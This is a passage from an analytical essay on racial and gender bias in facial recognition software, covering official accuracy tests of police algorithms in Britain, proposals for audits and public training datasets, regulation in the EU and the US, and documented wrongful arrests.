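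It is less clear how far these findings apply to commercial software. Academic collections hold up to about ten million images, while some companies have trained on more than 100 million and disclose little about those images. The Notre Dame experiments also concern differences between men and women, and changing the training data might do more to reduce the much larger gaps between people born in different regions. Gwilliam and colleagues measured accuracy, which combines both kinds of error, so their result does not show what happens to false positives at a single fixed threshold.

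### Image quality and false negatives

Training data is a weaker explanation for false negatives, which NIST attributes largely to photography. Besides underexposed dark skin, it mentions overexposed fair skin and cameras that photograph very tall or very short people's faces at an angle because nobody adjusts them. False positives, by contrast, occur even with excellent photographs, mainly between people whose faces are similar.

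In the Homeland Security test that Lewis and Crumpler cited in 2021, skin reflectance was a better predictor than self-reported race. This is what one would expect if cameras cause part of the problem, since a camera responds to light, and people who describe themselves as Black vary widely in skin tone. The result doesn't prove that cameras are the whole cause, because skin tone may correlate with other features of a face.

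### The algorithm that British police use

British police forces run about 25,000 facial recognition searches a month on about 19 million photographs taken in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an official test. They typically search with images from security cameras, phones, doorbells or social media. The software was version 5.5 of a product by the German company Cognitec.

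The government commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, which published the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (2025). The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, most from acting agencies and some from the police cadets. It searched for their faces in a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of men and women. When the gallery included the volunteer and no minimum match score was set, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

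The differences appeared in 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the gallery. The National Physical Laboratory ran the same searches with an Idemia algorithm that the Home Office had chosen as a replacement, and published the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). The table gives the share of searches that returned a false match, at thresholds where the two algorithms had similar overall rates.

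| Group | Cognitec | Idemia |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |

With Cognitec's algorithm, nearly 1 in 10 searches for a Black woman returned the wrong person, compared with almost none for a white volunteer. This kind of error harms the person in the gallery who is wrongly matched, usually someone from the same group as the person searched for, because the police may then take them for a suspect.

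The Cognitec results also show how absolute and relative differences can move in opposite directions as the threshold rises.

| Threshold | Black | White | Absolute difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 51.0% | 11.6% | 39.4 points | 4 |
| 0.75 | 23.7% | 2.4% | 21.3 points | 10 |
| 0.80 | 5.5% | 0.04% | 5.5 points | about 140 |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | none | undefined |

The ratio of 140 is very uncertain, because the standard error of the rate for white volunteers is as large as the rate itself. At 0.90 the algorithm made no false positives, but it missed about 8% of the people who were in the gallery. It missed 13.1% of Black volunteers, 8.7% of white volunteers and 2.1% of Asian volunteers.

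The police therefore had to choose between missing more suspects and wrongly listing more people. The Home Office says that, at the setting police used, the algorithm found the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the gallery. In the laboratory's figures, the algorithm reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

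Of the results in these tests, Idemia's support Crumpler best. Every genuine match scored at least 3981 and no false candidate scored above 3051, so a threshold of 3500 produced no errors for any group. Even at the lower threshold in the table, the rate for Black volunteers was only 1.6 times the rate for white volunteers, close to Klare's estimate. Idemia is also one of the three companies whose ratios fell steadily in NIST's tests.

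But the test was too small and too easy to show that the problem is gone. At the threshold in the table, the algorithm returned a false match for Black women almost five times as often as for Black men. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if such differences are not statistically significant, and it found that these were not. But the test included only 60 Black women, so a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. A perfect score doesn't rule out errors either. If each volunteer supplied about the same number of images, about 600 searches were for Black women, and zero errors in 600 searches is compatible with a true error rate as high as 1 in 200.

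The test photographs were also mostly sharp and well posed. The police gallery is about a hundred times larger than the test gallery, which could lead to more false matches unless the algorithm adjusts its scores to the gallery, as Idemia's appeared to do in 2019.

Live facial recognition, in which police cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, has a better record in Britain. According to a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from London's Metropolitan Police in 2024–25 were correct. The briefing also cites a 2023 analysis by the National Physical Laboratory that found no difference in performance between population groups. The ten false alerts in the police figures are too few to show whether errors on the street fell evenly across groups.

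Better software also makes no difference until the operator installs it. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec had already reached version 5.9. A marketing manager at the company said that the upgrades since 5.5 had "significantly minimized bias", but the laboratory's results can't verify this because they come from the older version.

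In December 2025 the Home Office expected to begin operational tests of the Idemia algorithm in early 2026. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. The inspectors also found that some users had submitted blurred images and images with several faces, which the laboratory's tests had largely excluded.

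## Audits, public training data and watchlists: the proposals and what became of them

To reduce bias, Crumpler proposed in his article for CSIS that federal, state and local authorities stop buying from vendors that had not passed an algorithmic audit. A regulator or government-accredited independent assessors would carry out the audit, which would include a check of the training data. Crumpler called this the easiest first step and wanted it to be compulsory at least for high-risk uses such as policing. He also proposed that NIST oversee the creation of public, demographically representative datasets that any company could use for training.

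Crumpler expected developers to object to the added time and cost, and to letting outsiders examine any part of their algorithms. A public dataset would make disclosure easier, because a company that trained only on public photographs would have no secret collection to protect. It would do less to persuade companies that already have huge private collections.

### What should an auditor check?

Publishing training photographs could violate the privacy of the people in them, so the Federation of American Scientists suggests that governments instead encourage companies to describe their data and the steps they took to balance it. But an auditor who sees only the description can't tell whether it is accurate.

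Even with full access to the training data, it isn't obvious what a good dataset looks like. Equal numbers of faces from each group do not guarantee equal error rates, so a system could pass a check of its data and still confuse people from one group far more often than others. The groups are also hard to define. The Federation of American Scientists asks whether Chinese and Japanese faces should count as one category or two, and where people of mixed ancestry belong. It considers a completely unbiased dataset an ill-defined goal.

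An auditor who measures error rates also has to define groups, but needs only the developer's finished software and labels for the test photographs. NIST already runs such tests and keeps the photographs private, so it is hard for developers to tune their software to them. Crumpler's audit would have covered more than training data, so it could have included one. The error rates would then be the better basis for a pass or fail, and the training-data check could help a developer find out why its system failed.

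### A federal office or a ban

Buolamwini and colleagues wrote their 2020 primer to accompany a white paper, *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild*, which called for a new federal office. They modeled the office on the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices according to their risk and intended use. Crumpler, by contrast, wanted vendors to pass an audit, but software that works well on passport portraits may work badly on security camera frames. A regulator that approves software for particular uses can allow it for passport portraits and forbid it for security cameras.

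In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warned that audits can harm the people they are meant to protect. Making a collection representative requires gathering more photographs of people from neglected groups, which puts their privacy at risk. IBM ran into this problem in 2019, when it released about a million Flickr photographs to help researchers reduce bias but had not asked the people in them. A public dataset overseen by NIST would face the same objection unless everyone in it had agreed, and getting consent from enough people would be slow and expensive.

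Some civil liberties groups do not want police to have face recognition at all. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) restates the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous whether or not it is fully accurate. Crumpler's forecast partly agrees, since he expected the main risks to come from software that works. But both of his concrete proposals address software that works less well for some groups, and neither would stop police from using an accurate, unbiased system to identify everyone at a protest.

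### What governments did

Crumpler cited an early EU proposal that training data be "sufficiently broad". The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires the training data of high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative" for their intended purpose. High-risk systems include those that identify people remotely, but not those that only verify a claimed identity. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

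In the United States, many states and cities instead restricted how police may use the software. The following examples come from the Federation of American Scientists and from *more than a dozen wrongful arrests*, by Yu and Wessler, two lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

| Place | Rule |
|---|---|
| Maryland | Police may use facial recognition only for specified serious crimes, and the defence must be told |
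| Montana and Utah | Police need a warrant |
| Detroit | Police need other evidence before putting a suspect found by facial recognition in a line-up, and may not seek an arrest warrant based only on such a lead and a photo line-up |
| Indiana | State law contains a protection similar to Detroit's rule on warrants |
| San Francisco and Boston | Police may not use facial recognition |
| Portland | Private companies may not use it in public places |

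Yu and Wessler count more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions that have banned police use of facial recognition. Members of Congress have also introduced a bill for a national moratorium on government use. None of the rules in the table depends on the software's accuracy or the photographs its developer used, so a detective in Detroit needs other evidence even if the algorithm has passed every test.

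The idea behind Crumpler's procurement proposal still has support. In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists recommended that governments use regulation or procurement guidelines to encourage or require companies to take part in evaluations and publish the results. Companies still take part in NIST's tests voluntarily, and most reveal little about their training data.

Public training datasets exist. BUPT, the collection with equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, is closer to Crumpler's idea than older collections such as Labeled Faces in the Wild, in which 77.5% of the images show men. But university researchers built it without NIST's oversight, and its four categories are very broad. Academic researchers also train on large collections of celebrity photographs, such as MS-Celeb-1M, which contains ten million images of about 100,000 people, but celebrities do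 not represent the general population.

### Why a fair algorithm can still affect one group more

Crumpler's watchlist argument is that police would identify and track Black men more often because Black men are overrepresented in mugshot databases. He wrote that better technology cannot solve this problem, which would exist even if the software were unbiased.

Suppose two hypothetical groups, A and B, have a million people each, and the police have photographs of 400,000 people from A and 100,000 from B. A camera captures 1,000 random people from each group. The software correctly identifies 99% of those whose photographs the police have, and makes no false matches. It identifies about 396 people from A and 99 from B. Although the software has the same miss rate for both groups, the police now know where four times as many people from A were.

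The gallery's composition also affects errors, because false matches mostly occur between people who look alike. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a group with more faces in the gallery will have more false positives, since the gallery is more likely to contain someone who looks like the person in the search photograph.

Suppose the false match rate is 1 in a million when the software compares two people from the same group and 1 in 100 million when it compares people from different groups. For a search for someone who is not in the gallery, the expected number of false matches is:

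- Person from A: 400,000 ÷ 1,000,000 + 100,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.401
- Person from B: 100,000 ÷ 1,000,000 + 400,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.104

A search for a person from group A therefore produces almost four times as many false matches as a search for a person from the other group, even though the algorithm has the same false match rate within both groups. This assumes the algorithm does not adjust its scores to the gallery.

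A false match puts the person in the gallery at risk. After 1,000 searches for people from A and 1,000 for people from B, none of them enrolled, about 404 false matches would point to enrolled people from A and 101 to enrolled people from B. Each enrolled person would run the same risk, but four times as many people from A are enrolled. If police instead ran 1,500 searches for people from A and 500 for people from B, the totals would be about 602 and 52, and an enrolled person from A would be about three times as likely to be falsely matched as one from B.

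Crumpler's statement that better technology can't help is therefore right about correct identifications but too strong about errors. If a better algorithm let police use a threshold that produced a tenth as many false matches, the expected numbers per search would fall to about 0.04 and 0.01. The ratio between them would still be four, though police could change it by changing whose photographs they keep.

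A dispute between the ACLU and Amazon shows why the gallery complicates tests of bias. The ACLU ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software, which matched 28 of them to other people's mugshots. People of colour were overrepresented among the 28. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80% when Amazon recommended 99% for police work, and that the mugshot gallery itself might have caused the racial pattern. The ACLU answered that inaccurate default settings were dangerous in themselves. Amazon's point about the gallery is plausible, because the gallery in the example above would produce a similar pattern even with an unbiased algorithm. But if police searched the same kind of gallery, people of colour would still be falsely matched disproportionately often.

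The choice of where to use the software can have a similar effect. From 2012 to 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, mainly in neighbourhoods where most residents were not white. Staff followed, confronted and searched customers because of false matches, and one of those searched was an 11-year-old girl. According to the Federation of American Scientists, regulators found higher false positive rates in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities and barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. Even with equal error rates, customers in those neighbourhoods would have suffered most of the errors because most of the cameras were there.

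Studies of American cities disagree about whether police use of facial recognition widens racial gaps in arrests. *Facial Recognition Systems in Policing and Racial Disparities in Arrests* (Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found larger gaps between Black and white arrest rates where police used facial recognition. *Police Facial Recognition Applications and Violent Crime Control in U.S. Cities* (Johnson and other colleagues, 2024) found that its use was associated with less violence and did not increase racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. Both results may be right, since police have more discretion over arrests for minor offences than for violent ones. The software's effect is also hard to separate from other differences between departments that adopt it and those that don't.

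### Wrongful arrests

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to facial recognition by March 2026. That spring, Yu and Wessler listed fourteen. The latest arrest on their list dates from August 2025, so their total is higher because their count was more complete, not because arrests had suddenly risen. Three of the fourteen had already happened when Crumpler wrote his article.

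The true number is higher. The list leaves out Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested for cheque fraud in 2024 and who later showed that he had not been at the bank. It includes only one arrest by New York police, but the Legal Aid Society, which defends people who cannot afford a lawyer, has seen seven in the city over five years, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. Adding Osorio and the other six gives 21, if Legal Aid uses the same standard as the ACLU. Other cases may never become known because police did not always tell defendants they had used the software, according to the AI Incident Database's summary of a Washington Post investigation.

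These numbers are small compared with the use of the technology. Police and child-protection organizations use facial recognition to find missing children and trafficking victims, and it led to 2,878 arrests in the New York Police Department's first five years of using it. But nobody knows how many of those arrests were mistaken, so the known cases can't be turned into an error rate.

Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested are Black. Algorithms that make more false matches between Black people could explain this, but so could Black people's overrepresentation in mugshot galleries or police searching for Black suspects more often. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* points out that more cases involving white people could weaken the argument that the software is biased. The fourteen known cases already include several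 white people, among them Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma.

Williams's case also shows a gap in Crumpler's procurement proposal. After a fraudster withdrew money from bank branches in Maryland, an investigator at the bank's headquarters emailed the suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a facial recognition search and sent back Williams's name. Detectives compared the photographs, thought the women looked similar and obtained warrants without checking whether Williams had been in Maryland. She had never been there, and she spent six months in jail. The Maryland police had not run the search themselves, so a rule about which software they could buy might not have prevented the arrest.

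### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Grother and colleagues pointed out that the outcome of an investigative search depends on the human reviewer. Such searches ordinarily return candidates who merely look like the suspect, and this leads to a wrongful arrest only if police treat the resemblance as an identification.

The Federation of American Scientists quotes a commentator who considers it "stunningly easy" to design rules that remove most of the risk of discrimination, for example by requiring additional confirmation of a match. But it also reviews studies showing that people miss many of the algorithms' mistakes, which tend to involve pairs of faces that people also find difficult. Some current systems are more accurate than the typical person, and adding a weaker human judgement to an algorithm's result sometimes made the result less accurate.

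People also recognize faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races. Human review can therefore introduce a racial difference in accuracy even when the algorithm has none.

A witness is not always an independent check either. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to photo line-ups that included a person the software had selected. Witnesses picked that person because the others in the line-up looked less like the suspect.

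A photo line-up can add little evidence when facial recognition software chose the candidate for looking like the suspect. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the software's top candidate is the right person in 40% of cases, and that witnesses pick the right person from a line-up 80% of the time. If they picked an innocent candidate only 10% of the time, a pick would raise the probability that police had the right person from 40% to 84%. If they pick an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 47%. Detroit's policy addresses this problem by barring police from seeking a warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up.

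In several cases, checking other evidence would have worked better. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking, but the woman in the surveillance footage was visibly not pregnant. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. In New York, Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described, but the victim picked him from a photo line-up and he spent two days in custody.

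NYPD policy already required a specialist unit to review possible matches and detectives to treat a match only as a lead. In November 2026 the city's police watchdog reported gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, although it found that the department largely complied with the city's law on surveillance technology. *Biometrics* (2026), a summary of press coverage by the facial recognition vendor CaraComp, adds that about a third of searches by the department's Intelligence Division lacked the supervisor's review that the policy requires.

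Courts may give such rules more force. Osorio alleges in a complaint that police policy in Florence, Kentucky, also treated matches only as leads, but that a detective relied solely on one. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in November 2026 (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and that the detective did not have immunity at this stage. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided what happened.

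### Failures and systems that work as intended

Crumpler predicted that the main risks would increasingly come from cases in which the technology "works exactly as it is meant to". The wrongful arrests are hard to classify this way. Police named the wrong person, which is the kind of harm he expected to decline, but a search that returns lookalikes is working as designed, since, as Yu and Wessler write, the software is meant to find similar faces. A more accurate algorithm would more often put the right person at the top of the list if that person were in the gallery, but otherwise it would still return the most similar innocent people.

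The risk he had in mind, accurate identification on a large scale, has also become real. The Chinese government has used facial recognition widely to watch Uyghurs, and the Israeli government uses it to track Palestinians. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses it to identify people and determine their immigration status. The Federation of American Scientists warns that people who know they are being watched may be less willing to protest. In immigration enforcement, the same system carries both kinds of risk, because a correct match can lead to a deportation and a false one can lead officers to detain a citizen.
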